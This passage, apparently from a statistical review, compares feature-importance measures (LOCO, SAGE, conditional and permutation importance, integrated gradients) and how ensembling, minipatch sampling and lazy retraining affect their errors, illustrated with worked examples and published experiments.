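Either way, adding trees would not solve the problem, because all the trees share the bias. The reduced forest does not have this bias, since it has no effect of W to learn. Proposition 4.7 fails in this situation.

The size of the underestimate depends partly on how one computes LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman average the squared gap between the two forests' predictions, which is more sensitive to model error than the difference in risk that Paillard and colleagues use. If the full model's slope for the part of W that the other features cannot predict were 4 instead of 5, with no other errors, the normalised importance would be 16 using the squared gap and 24 using the difference in risk. So although the simulation is strong evidence that forests flatten the effects of correlated features, it probably overstates the resulting error in a LOCO importance computed from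 risks.

As a remedy, Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a "residual forest". They fit a linear regression, train a forest on its residuals (the parts of the outcome that the regression did not explain), and add the two predictions. The regression captures the linear effects without a forest's shrinkage.

The simulation is ideal for this method because the true relationship is linear, so the linear fit leaves almost no signal for the forest to fit. The benefit can disappear when the effects are curved. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 5 cos(W) + 5 cos(Z₁) plus noise, and the features are normal with mean zero. The cosine is symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit is flat and the residual forest is practically an ordinary forest.

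## Why ensembling helps some importance measures more than others

SAGE, conditional importance and permutation importance resemble LOCO in that each subtracts one average loss from another. They differ in how they get a prediction "without" the feature. LOCO refits the model, while the other three usually alter the inputs of a model that is already trained. Under squared loss, an ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members minus their spread, so for all four measures

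importance of the ensemble − average of the members' importances = (members' spread with the feature) − (members' spread without it)

Averaging the predictions first therefore makes a difference only if removing the feature changes how much the members disagree.

### SAGE averages LOCO over subsets

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE because LOCO gives zero to both of two features that duplicate each other, however useful they are. SAGE averages what a feature contributes to every possible set of other features. For a set S, the predictive power v(S) is the risk of always predicting the mean, minus the risk of a predictor that uses only the features in S. The SAGE value of feature j is

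SAGE(j) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, including the empty set. With d features, these sets have d possible sizes, from 0 to d − 1. Each size gets a total weight of 1/d, split equally among the sets of that size. These weights come from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With these weights, the SAGE values of all features add up to the predictive power of the full model.

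The risk of predicting the mean cancels inside the bracket, leaving the risk with S alone minus the risk with S and j. If both predictors are the oracles for their features, this difference is the LOCO importance of j in a study that measured only S and j. A population SAGE value is therefore a weighted average of LOCO values, as Verdinelli and Wasserman point out.

In the running example, where Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, the SAGE value of X₁ is the equally weighted average of how much X₁ lowers the risk on its own and how much it lowers the risk when added to X₂. When r is 0.9, these reductions are 8.41 and 0.76, so the SAGE value is about 4.6. The same calculation gives about 4.0 for X₂. DFI gave the same two values.

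With 20 features there are over a million sets, so nobody refits a model for each. Covert and colleagues train one model and, for each set S, average its predictions over the features missing from S. Ideally the analyst draws the missing features from their distribution given the features in S. This is called conditional SAGE, and averaging the oracle predictor this way gives exactly the oracle for S. Because the conditional distributions are hard to estimate, in practice Covert and colleagues draw the missing features independently of the features in S. This version, marginal SAGE, has a different target. When r is 0.9, its population values are 5.8 for X₁ and 2.8 for X₂.

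### The error in SAGE

Each risk in the SAGE formula can be written as an oracle risk plus an excess risk. If E(S) is the excess risk of the predictor for S, then

SAGE estimate − population SAGE = Σ w(S) × [E(S) − E(S with j)] + a term of order n^(−1/2)

Paillard and colleagues state this theorem with the opposite sign inside the bracket because their proof drops the minus sign that the risk has in predictive power. The sign given here agrees with their LOCO theorem because, when S contains all the other features, the bracket is the excess risk of the reduced model minus that of the full model.

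If the draws are exact, conditional SAGE never overestimates a feature's importance, apart from test-set error. Let h be the fitted model minus the oracle. Averaging the fitted model over the missing features also averages h over them, and averaging h over more features never increases its mean square. E(S) is therefore never larger than E(S with j), so every bracket is zero or negative.

In this case, averaging the members' predictions brings the expected SAGE value closer to the truth or leaves it unchanged. This is because each bracket is minus the mean square of one part of h, and the mean square of an average is at most the average of the mean squares. LOCO has no such guarantee, because the errors of two separately trained models need not be related.

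The guarantee extends to marginal SAGE only if the features are independent. Otherwise, averaging the oracle over independent draws does not give the best predictor for S, so E(S) is no longer an excess risk and can be negative. Marginal SAGE is then also more sensitive than conditional SAGE to errors in the fitted model. If r is 0.9 and the fitted coefficient of X₁ is 1.8 instead of 2, conditional SAGE for X₁ falls by 0.02 and marginal SAGE by 0.22.

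Paillard and colleagues ran SAGE on the same three test functions as LOCO. For both networks and forests, the ensemble's SAGE values had lower mean squared errors than its members' values did on average, and they generally separated relevant from null features better. The rankings were also more stable across cross-validation folds. As with LOCO, the advantage was larger with bagging than with seed averaging. The theory predicts the lower expected error for Friedman 1, because its features are independent. The other two functions have correlated features, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory for those functions.

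In the UK Biobank data, SAGE was so slow that Paillard and colleagues computed it on only 1,024 test participants per fold. Leptin and two other proteins that had ranked high by LOCO also ranked high by SAGE. The average of the members' SAGE values varied more across folds than the ensemble's values did, and it gave less importance to the protein IGFBP-1. The researchers call this an underestimate, although nobody knows the true value. Part of the gap arises because SAGE values add up to the model's predictive power, which was about 62% of the variance of BMI for the ensemble and 54% for its average member. The members' values must therefore be about 13% lower overall.

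### Conditional importance and its first-order error

Conditional importance (CFI) has the same target as LOCO, up to a factor of two, but does not refit the model. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe a version that works with any model:

1. Train the model once on all the features.
2. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict feature j from the other features.
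3. For each test case, split the value of feature j into this prediction and a residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the test cases and add them back to the predictions.
5. Record how much the first model's average loss rises on the altered cases, and average over several shuffles.

In the running example, step 3 splits X₁ into rX₂ and a residual that cannot be predicted from X₂, and only the residual moves between cases. The altered cases therefore look like real ones, provided the residual has the same distribution whatever the values of the other features.

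*Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) divides CFI by two to match LOCO. Reyero Lobo and colleagues list this halved CFI as one of several formulas for the same population value.

The two values are equal for the oracle predictor f*, but an analyst has only a fitted model, f* + h. The loss on the altered cases gains the mean square of h on those cases, and the loss on the original cases gains the mean square of h there. If the redraw is exact, the altered cases have the same distribution as the original ones, so the two mean squares are equal and cancel. What remains is

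halved CFI − LOCO importance = E[Cov(f*(X), h(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

The right side is the average covariance between the oracle's prediction and the model's error when only feature j varies. It is linear in h, so the error for an average of models is the average of their errors. Averaging predictions therefore gives the same expected result as averaging importances. Any difference between them on a finite test set comes from chance differences between the original and the altered cases.

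Both strategies can still improve on a single model, because member errors that point in different directions partly cancel whether the analyst averages the models before computing the importance or averages the importances afterward. Neither strategy corrects an error that every member shares, such as a 10% shrinkage of the coefficient of X₁.

The experiments are consistent with this. Paillard and colleagues found negligible differences between the two strategies for CFI on all three test functions, with both networks and forests, and with both bagging and seed averaging.

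### Which error vanishes faster

Paillard and colleagues remark that the linear term in CFI "typically vanishes faster than the quadratic excess risk terms governing LOCO". For small errors in the model, the reverse is true. Take the running example with r = 0, where the true importance of X₁ is 4, and suppose that only the coefficient of X₁ is wrong:

| Fitted coefficient of X₁ (true value 2) | Halved CFI | LOCO with an oracle reduced model |
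|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.84 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.96 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

Halving the error in the coefficient halves the error in CFI but divides the error in LOCO by four.

The remark seems to rest on how Paillard and colleagues write the linear term. They use the average signed difference between the model and the oracle, which they take from a proposition in the 2024 paper. For the model 1.8X₁ + X₂, that average is zero because X₁ has mean zero, but halved CFI is still off by 0.4. The proof of the proposition multiplies the model's error by the change in the oracle's prediction when the feature is redrawn. This product can be large even when the error averages zero.

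Another advantage of CFI is that the covariance is zero for a null feature, however poor the model is, because the oracle's prediction does not change with the feature. The useless feature X₃ from an earlier example has an expected CFI of exactly zero, compared with an expected LOCO importance of −0.10.

For a relevant feature, CFI is affected only by errors in how the model responds to that feature. LOCO is affected by every error that the full and reduced models do not share, including errors in how they respond to other features. When the model is poor and has many features, these errors can add up to more than CFI's linear term.

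Simulations in the 2024 paper fit this account. The paper is about predicting treatment effects, meaning how much a treatment changes a patient's expected outcome, but the algebra is the same. The simulated data had 50 features with correlations of 0.5, and 10 of the features mattered. The researchers measured how much the estimated importance of one relevant feature varied over 100 datasets. When the true effect was linear, CFI and LOCO had similar variances. CFI's was lower in small samples, but LOCO's fell faster as the samples grew, as one would expect from a second-order error. When the true effect was a polynomial with interactions, CFI's variance was much lower, sometimes by orders of magnitude, although the gap narrowed with more data.

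CFI also depends on the model that predicts the feature from the others. In the running example with r = 0.9, suppose the analyst has the oracle predictor but estimates the slope of X₁ on X₂ as 0.8 instead of 0.9. Halved CFI is then 0.80 instead of 0.76. This error is proportional to the square of the slope error, and ensembling outcome models cannot reduce it.

### Permutation importance with correlated features

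Paillard and colleagues argue that permutation importance (PFI) behaves like CFI, since it too applies a single model to both the original and the altered inputs. They assume, as Bénard and colleagues did, that every shuffled input has training data nearby. But the squared errors cancel only if shuffling leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, and this requires the shuffled feature to be independent of the others. Otherwise PFI has a linear error like CFI's plus a remainder,

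(mean square of h on shuffled inputs) − (mean square of h on real inputs)

Chamma and colleagues had already derived a case of this in 2023. They showed that, for a linear model, the PFI of a null feature correlated with relevant ones converges to a product of two errors as the test set grows, rather than to zero. One error is in the null feature's own coefficient, and the other is in the coefficients of the features correlated with it.

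For example, let Y = X₂ + noise, with r = 0.9, so that X₁ is a null feature. Consider these two fitted models and their average:

| Model | Excess risk | PFI of X₁ (true value 0) | Halved CFI of X₁ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0 |
| −0.2X₁ + 1.2X₂ | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Ensemble, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the two importances leaves the error at 0.072, while the ensemble has no error. The members' errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the ensemble. But PFI here depends on the square of the error, so both members' importances are too high.

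Relevant features show the same effect. The models 2.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and 1.3X₁ + 1.7X₂, from the discussion of the Rashomon effect, average to the oracle for the running example. Their spread is 0.098 on real inputs and 0.98 on shuffled ones, so the average of their importance scores for X₁ is too high by the difference, about 0.88. Hooker and colleagues saw this inflation in neural networks.

Removing the inflation usually makes PFI more accurate, but it can make PFI less accurate if the inflation was offsetting another error. For example, if both coefficients of X₁ were lower by 0.2 and both coefficients of X₂ higher by 0.1, the average importance of X₁ would be 7.8 and its importance in the ensemble would be 6.9. The average would be closer to the true value of 8 because the inflation would offset part of the shrinkage in the coefficients of X₁.

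Paillard and colleagues tested PFI with 512 observations, pooling the results for networks and forests. The ensembles predicted much better than their members, but their importances were barely more accurate or better at identifying relevant features. The researchers take this as confirmation that the squared errors cancel. However, the features were independent in one of the three test functions and had correlations of only 0.3 in the others. Shuffling raises the mean square of X₁ − X₂ from 1.4 to 2 at a correlation of 0.3, but from 0.2 to 2 at a correlation of 0.9. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly correlated features, for which ensembling should matter most.

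### Integrated gradients

For integrated gradients, the two strategies agree exactly on every prediction. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, and the same is true of integrals. The remaining factor in the formula, the distance from the baseline to the input, is the same for every member. With B members and a shared baseline,

IG_j(x) for the ensemble = (1/B) × [IG_j(x) for f₁ + … + IG_j(x) for f_B]

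This equality requires no assumption about the data or the models' accuracy, but the attributions must explain the same output that the ensemble averages. It fails if an ensemble of classifiers averages probabilities but the analyst computes attributions for the raw scores that each network converts into probabilities.

It also fails once the analyst averages the absolute values of many attributions into a global score. In the earlier example with models 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ and −0.2X₁ + 1.2X₂ and a baseline of zero, the attributions to X₁ for a case with X₁ = 1 are 0.2 and −0.2. These average to zero, which is the ensemble's attribution, but their absolute values average to 0.2. Over the whole population, the global score of this useless feature is 0.16 if one averages the members' scores and 0 for the ensemble.

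The ensemble's global score is never higher than the average of its members' global scores, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The two are equal when the members' attributions have the same sign in every case. If the scores use squares instead of absolute values, any difference between the members' attributions makes the ensemble's score lower than the average, even if the signs match. For example, if the members are 2.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and 1.3X₁ + 1.7X₂, the mean absolute attribution of X₁ is 1.6 both for the ensemble and averaged over members, but the mean square is 4 for the ensemble and 4.5 averaged over members. Paillard and colleagues treat only single predictions and report no experiment on global scores.

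### Choosing the target first

Textbooks and reviews often sort importance measures by whether they refit the model, average over missing features or alter the inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that an analyst should first choose the population value to estimate and then a way to estimate it. LOCO and halved CFI estimate the same value, so it makes sense to compare their accuracy. Conditional and marginal SAGE can disagree without either being wrong, because they estimate different values.

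In a test with boosted trees on 5,000 simulated observations of ten correlated features, methods with the same target gave similar importances to a relevant feature, whatever technique they used. For a null feature, LOCO, CFI, PFI and marginal SAGE gave values near zero, but conditional SAGE did not. Its nonzero value comes from its target, not from estimation error. If two features have a correlation of 0.6 and only one affects the outcome, the population value of conditional SAGE for the other is 18% of the total.

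Ewald and colleagues concluded that PFI is suited only to detecting whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that an oracle predictor ignores a null feature, so shuffling that feature does not change its predictions. This is correct for the oracle, but a fitted model can still give a null feature a positive PFI, as in the example above. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no fully valid test based on PFI.

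For choosing which features to keep, this favours LOCO or CFI over conditional SAGE. But LOCO can be a poor guide when many features overlap. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether the importances of the features in a subset, added together, predicted how well the retrained model performed. The correlations were:

| Data | LOCO | PFI | SAGE |
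|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Credit quality | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer genes | −0.04 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Images of handwritten digits | −0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Removing one pixel from an image hardly affects a retrained model, so the LOCO estimates for pixels probably consist mostly of differences in excess risk. The test suits SAGE, whose weights make the sum of its values over any subset of features approximate that subset's predictive power, but PFI did almost exactly as well with much less computation.

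The amount of computation also depends on the technique. Du and colleagues rate LOCO, CFI and Shapley-based measures as equally demanding to compute and PFI as undemanding. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect refitting to take more computation than CFI, because a model of the outcome usually has to be more complex than a model of one feature given the others. In their analysis of bike rentals, the refitting methods also varied more from run to run. They recommend averaging predictions before computing importance, citing the 2026 paper, which shares two of their authors. This is a sensible default, but it probably won't make a difference for CFI.

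The table below assumes squared loss and d features. A first-order error is proportional to the error in the model's predictions, and a second-order error is proportional to the square of that error. The last column compares the importance of the ensemble with the average of the members' importances.

| Measure | Target | Models to train per ensemble member | Error from the model | Effect of ensembling |
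|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Rise in risk when the feature is removed | d + 1 | Second order | Usually more accurate, but can be worse if the full and reduced models have different biases |
| Conditional SAGE | LOCO averaged over all subsets | 1, plus a way to draw missing features given the others | Second order | Never less accurate in expectation if the draws are exact |
| Marginal SAGE | A similar average with missing features drawn independently | 1 | First order if features are correlated, otherwise second order | More accurate in experiments |
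| Halved CFI | Same as LOCO | 1, plus d models of the features that all members can share | First order; zero for null features | None in expectation |
| PFI | Rise in the oracle's risk when the feature is shuffled | 1 | First order, plus a second-order remainder if features are correlated | None in expectation if features are independent; otherwise removes inflation from disagreement among members |
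| Integrated gradients, one prediction | The oracle's attribution for a chosen baseline | 1 | First order | None |
| Integrated gradients, mean absolute value | The oracle's mean absolute attribution | 1 | First order | Equal or lower scores, and lower when members disagree on signs |

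## Estimating LOCO without refitting or splitting the data, 2022 to 2026

Plain LOCO requires training a new model for every feature in addition to the full model, so a study of 500 features needs 501 models. It also requires holding back test data, often half of the total, which makes the models less accurate and the confidence intervals wider. Minipatch ensembles avoid both requirements, but their intervals cover a different quantity. Lazy training and warm starts only reduce the computation needed for refitting.

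### Minipatch ensembles

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, proposed a method called LOCO-MP. It trains many small models, each on a "minipatch", which is a random subset of both the rows and the columns of the data. With N rows and M features, the steps are:

1. Draw n rows and m features at random and train a model f_k on them alone. Repeat this K times, usually thousands.
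2. For each row i, average the predictions of all the models trained without that row. This is the full prediction, f₋ᵢ.
3. For each feature j, average the predictions of only those models trained without row i and without feature j. This is the reduced prediction, f₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ.
4. Subtract the two losses. With squared loss, the score for row i is

Δᵢ = (Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(Xᵢ))² − (Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ))²

5. Average the scores over all N rows. The confidence interval is the one from split-sample LOCO, except that it uses the scores of all N rows instead of half of them.

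Suppose that the data have six rows and three features, that the outcome in row 1 is 3, and that the analyst trains six models:

| Minipatch | Rows | Features | Prediction for row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | X₁, X₂ | not used |
| B | 2, 3, 5 | X₁, X₃ | 2.6 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | X₂, X₃ | 1.2 |
| D | 2, 5, 6 | X₁, X₂ | 3.0 |
| E | 1, 3, 6 | X₂, X₃ | not used |
| F | 2, 4, 5 | X₂, X₃ | 0.8 |

Models B, C, D and F were trained without row 1, and their predictions for it average 1.9. Of these, only C and F were also trained without X₁, and their predictions average 1.0. The squared errors of the two averages are 1.21 and 4, so X₁'s score on row 1 is 4 − 1.21 = 2.79. Only D was trained without both row 1 and X₃. It predicts row 1 perfectly, so X₃'s score is 0 − 1.21 = −1.21. Every row serves as test data for the models trained without it, and scoring a feature requires no further training.

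The same models can also measure interactions. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) adds the LOCO importances of two features and subtracts the importance of the pair. A positive result suggests an interaction, and a negative one suggests shared information. *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Allen, 2025) reports that with 20 features, the minipatch version took about 20 seconds, while competing methods took over 24 hours.

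Once the ensemble is trained, the importance scores take almost no extra computation, but the ensemble can require many models. The simulations described below used 18,000 small models for as few as 50 features, while plain LOCO needs 51 larger ones. The method therefore saves the most computation when there are many features or when training time rises steeply with the amount of data.

### Why the interval can reuse the data

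The scores for different rows are not independent, because they come from almost the same training data. Gan and colleagues rely on a central limit theorem for cross-validation, which applies if removing one row barely changes the predictions. Minipatches satisfy this condition for any type of model, since each row is in only a fraction n/N of them.

The theory therefore requires small minipatches. Gan and colleagues suggest about √N rows, or 100 rows when N is 10,000. A flexible model may learn little from 100 rows, and averaging many such models does not remove the bias they share.

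Null features are again a problem, because the variance of their scores can approach zero. Gan and colleagues therefore widen the interval by an amount proportional to (n/N) × log N. The right amount also depends on how much predictions can differ between minipatches, which the analyst has to estimate by a rule of thumb.

### The target is the importance to the ensemble

These intervals cover a fitted-model importance, which is the risk of the reduced ensemble minus the risk of the full one. Paillard and colleagues want the population importance, so they count the difference between the excess risks of the reduced and full models as an error. Here that difference is part of the target, so an interval can have perfect coverage even if the ensemble predicts badly.

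The gap can be large. In the running example, Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise with r = 0, suppose that each minipatch has one feature and enough rows to learn its effect. Half the models are then 2X₁ and half are X₂:

| | Predictor | Risk | Target | Population importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 2.25 | | |
| Without X₁ | X₂ | 5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Without X₂ | 2X₁ | 2 | −0.25 | 1 |

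X₂ helps predict the outcome, but its importance to this ensemble is negative because leaving it out removes the weaker models and gives the stronger ones full weight.

Gan and colleagues derived a general formula for linear relationships, independent features with variance 1 and least-squares models. Let γ = m/M be the share of features in each minipatch, and let βⱼ be the coefficient of feature j. Apart from small terms, the target is

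γ(2 − γ)βⱼ² − γ(2 − γ(2M − 1)/(M − 1)) × (average squared coefficient of the other features)

The formula follows from the way the ensemble shrinks coefficients. Only a share γ of the models include a given feature, so the ensemble's coefficient is γβⱼ instead of βⱼ, and more data does not correct this. The target still ranks the features correctly because it increases with βⱼ², but its value differs from the population importance.

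For a null feature, the formula usually gives a slightly negative value, so a test for positive importance rarely produces a false positive. Gan and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear simulations, except when features were correlated. Suppose Y = X₂ + noise, X₁ is a null feature with a correlation of 0.9 with X₂, and each minipatch includes each feature with probability 0.1. Most models that include X₁ lack X₂, so they use X₁ as a substitute. The importance of X₁ to the ensemble is then about 0.12, although its population importance is zero.

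### When only a few features matter

Random sampling of columns wastes most of the models if most features are irrelevant. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) tried LOCO-MP on 200 observations of 500 correlated features, with about 12% of the features in each minipatch. LOCO-MP separated relevant from irrelevant features better than split-sample LOCO did, but still not clearly.

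The problem is worse with smaller minipatches. If 5 of 500 features matter and each minipatch has 24 features, about 78% of them contain none of the five. Each relevant feature is in fewer than 5% of the models, so its coefficient in the linear ensemble is less than 5% of the true value.

Liu and Zheng's solution is to sample promising features more often. The first round gives every feature the same probability. After each round, the algorithm computes the LOCO scores and updates the probabilities:

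1. Shift all the scores by the same amount, so that the lowest is slightly above zero.
2. Cut off the highest scores at a common limit.
3. Set the probabilities in proportion to the results, so that a minipatch still has about m features on average. The limit in step 2 ensures that no probability exceeds a maximum, such as 0.9.

For example, ten features might have scores of 4, 1 and eight zeros, with an average of three features per minipatch. Every probability then starts at 0.3. If step 1 adds 0.01 to each score, the limit in step 2 is 0.06. The first two features then get a probability of 0.9 and the other eight get 0.15. The probabilities no longer reflect the fourfold difference between the top two scores, but both features are now in most models.

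The maximum probability has to be below 1 because LOCO needs some models without the feature. Irrelevant features also keep a small probability, so a feature that scored low by chance can score higher later.

Liu and Zheng use the final probabilities to select features. They prove that this selects exactly the relevant features when the features are independent, their effects are additive, and the LOCO scores are accurate enough.

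### LOCO-AdaMP

*LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) uses the last round's ensemble as a predictor and computes LOCO intervals for it. The formulas are the same as in LOCO-MP, but the proof is harder because the sampling probabilities depend on all the rows, so even a model trained without row i depends on that row indirectly. Cheng and Zheng prove that removing one row changes the probabilities too little to affect the interval in large samples.

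The sample sizes they tested are far from meeting their conditions. One condition requires N to be much larger than m^(8(T − 1)), where m is the number of features per minipatch and T is the number of rounds. With 15 features per minipatch and five rounds, as in the simulations with 50 features, this bound is more than 10³⁷. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but ordinary sample sizes don't meet it, so the evidence for them has to come from the simulations.

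These simulations used 200 observations of either 50 or 500 features. Five features had coefficients of 2.5, 2.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 1, and the noise had variance 1. Some designs replaced the linear effects with curves and steps. In another, the weakest relevant feature, X₅, had a correlation of 0.9 with a null feature, X₆. The base models were ridge regression, decision trees and kernel ridge regression. Each minipatch had 69 rows.

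LOCO-AdaMP had the lowest test error of the LOCO methods in every setting, and its advantage was largest with 500 features. In many settings it also predicted better than a single conventional model trained on all 200 observations.

Cheng and Zheng checked the coverage of 90% intervals for X₅ and X₆ on 100 simulated datasets per setting, each with 200 to 2,000 observations. Coverage was close to 90% in most settings and lower in a few. The true targets were estimated from 10,000 test points, and after an adjustment for the random error in those estimates, coverage reached 90% in almost all settings.

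In tests at the 10% level with 50 features, LOCO-AdaMP detected weak effects of X₅ more often than LOCO-MP or split-sample LOCO did. When X₅ had no effect, LOCO-AdaMP rejected the null hypothesis less than 10% of the time. However, X₅ was then unrelated to every relevant feature, so this result doesn't cover the harder case of a null feature correlated with a relevant one.

Part of the gain in power comes from a larger target. For X₅ with linear effects and independent features, Gan and colleagues' formula and a similar calculation for adaptive sampling give these values, ignoring estimation error:

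| Importance of X₅ | 50 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 1 |
| Target of LOCO-MP | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Target of LOCO-AdaMP, if X₅ reaches a probability of 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here adaptive sampling brings the target close to the population value, but with correlated features it can push the target too high. In the design where X₅ and X₆ have a correlation of 0.9, the population importance of X₅ is only 0.19, because X₆ is a good substitute. LOCO-AdaMP often identified X₅ as important, while the other methods' intervals included zero.

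The reason may be the choice of reduced model. LOCO-AdaMP keeps the sampling probabilities it learned when X₅ was available. Suppose these are 0.9 for X₅ and 0.15 for X₆. Without X₅, few of the remaining models include X₆, so the reduced ensemble predicts poorly and the importance of X₅ is about 0.77. If the algorithm relearned the probabilities without X₅ and the probability for X₆ rose to 0.9, the importance of X₅ would be about 0.19.

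Cheng and Zheng considered relearning the probabilities but prefer to keep them fixed, because this isolates the effect of removing the feature from the ensemble the analyst has trained. That is reasonable for explaining the ensemble, but the relearned version is the relevant one for deciding whether to stop measuring X₅.

### Genes and cognitive decline

Cheng and Zheng also predicted a score of overall cognition from the activity of 86 genes in brain tissue from 507 participants in studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Over ten random splits, each using 70% of the people for training, LOCO-AdaMP's test error was about 20% to 30% lower than that of LOCO-MP and split-sample LOCO.

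LOCO-AdaMP selected two genes, RP11-599B13.6 and AL162497.1, in all ten splits, and a third, TTTY14, in one. LOCO-MP also selected a few genes in nine or ten splits. Split-sample LOCO and four other methods, including that of Williamson and colleagues, selected no gene in five or more splits. A random forest using only LOCO-AdaMP's top two genes had a lower test error than forests using any number of another method's top genes, up to 50.

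The low test error is the better evidence, because it comes from people outside the training data. The stability is less impressive, because any two training sets share about 70% of their people. A selected gene also need not play a role in the disease. TTTY14, which Allen also lists among the genes that LOCO-MP found, is on the Y chromosome, so its activity largely indicates a person's sex.

### When the target approaches the population value

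Zhao and Williamson worked out when an interval from LOCO-MP is also valid for population importance. The main condition is that the full and the reduced ensemble both approach their oracles faster than n^(−1/4), where n is now the total sample size. If they do and the feature is not null, estimates from LOCO-MP and from the refitting method of Williamson and colleagues have the same distribution in large samples.

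In the linear setting above, uniformly sampling a fixed fraction of the features cannot meet this condition if the fraction is below 1, because the coefficients stay too small no matter how much data there is.

Zhao and Williamson's simulation with 60 features, where a straight-line model underestimated the population importance of 0.071, also covered other base models. Each minipatch had 80% of the rows and 80% of the features:

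| Method and base model | Average estimate | Coverage of the population value by 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO-MP, logistic regression (the correct form) | 0.069 | 92% |
| LOCO-MP, linear regression | 0.059 | 59% |
| LOCO-MP, three random forests | 0.036 to 0.054 | 0% to 8% |
| Refitting, logistic regression | 0.072 | 88% |
| Refitting, linear regression | 0.062 | 90% |
| Refitting, random forest | 0.059 | 58% |

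Intervals from refitting with linear regression cover the population value more often mainly because they are about three times as wide. The forests' intervals also missed the fitted-model importance at least 89% of the time. This does not contradict Gan and colleagues' theorem, because Zhao and Williamson compared the intervals with one fixed value per type of forest, not with the importance to each trained ensemble.

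Overlapping groups of features create a further gap between LOCO-MP and refitting. In another simulation, three overlapping groups together contained all the relevant features. Both methods found all three groups in all 500 datasets, but LOCO-MP gave each group an importance of 0.080, while refitting gave about 0.053. Any minipatch that contained one of the groups also contained features of the other two. When LOCO-MP left out one group, it therefore discarded every model that used any of the three, whereas a refitted model could still use the relevant features outside the omitted group.

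### Cheaper refits

Other researchers keep the reduced model of ordinary LOCO but shorten its training. Gao and colleagues did this for neural networks in *Lazy estimation of variable importance for large neural networks* (2022). Lazy training starts from the weights θ of the full network and assumes that the reduced network needs only a small change δ. The network is then almost linear in that change:

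f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + (gradient of f with respect to θ) × δ

Finding δ requires a penalised linear regression, which is much faster than training a network. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to yes/no outcomes with a penalised logistic regression.

Singh and colleagues also tighten the error bound. They say the error in the 2022 analysis could be of order n^(−1/2), the same order as the test-set error, while the error in their own analysis shrinks faster. Confidence intervals for population importance need the faster rate.

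Sun and Raskutti (2024) combine a warm start with early stopping. They start training the reduced model from the full model's weights and stop after relatively few steps, so the approach also suits models that learn in small steps.

Both approaches start the reduced model from the full one, which could make the two models share more of their excess risk, and the shared part cancels in LOCO. But both lazy-training papers build on the framework of Williamson and colleagues, which does not use this cancellation because it requires each model to approach its own oracle fast enough.

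Incomplete training also adds an error that the two models do not share. Suppose that r is 0.9 in the running example and that the full model is the oracle, 2X₁ + X₂. Setting X₁ to its mean gives X₂ as the starting point, while the reduced oracle is 2.8X₂:

| Progress from the starting point to the reduced oracle | Reduced model | LOCO importance of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | X₂ | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.9X₂ | 1.57 |
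| 90% | 2.62X₂ | 0.79 |
| 100% | 2.8X₂ | 0.76 |

Stopping training halfway doubles the estimated importance of X₁, because the model has not yet learned to use X₂ as a substitute. The error is largest for correlated features. If r were 0, X₂ would already be the reduced oracle and the model would need no further training.
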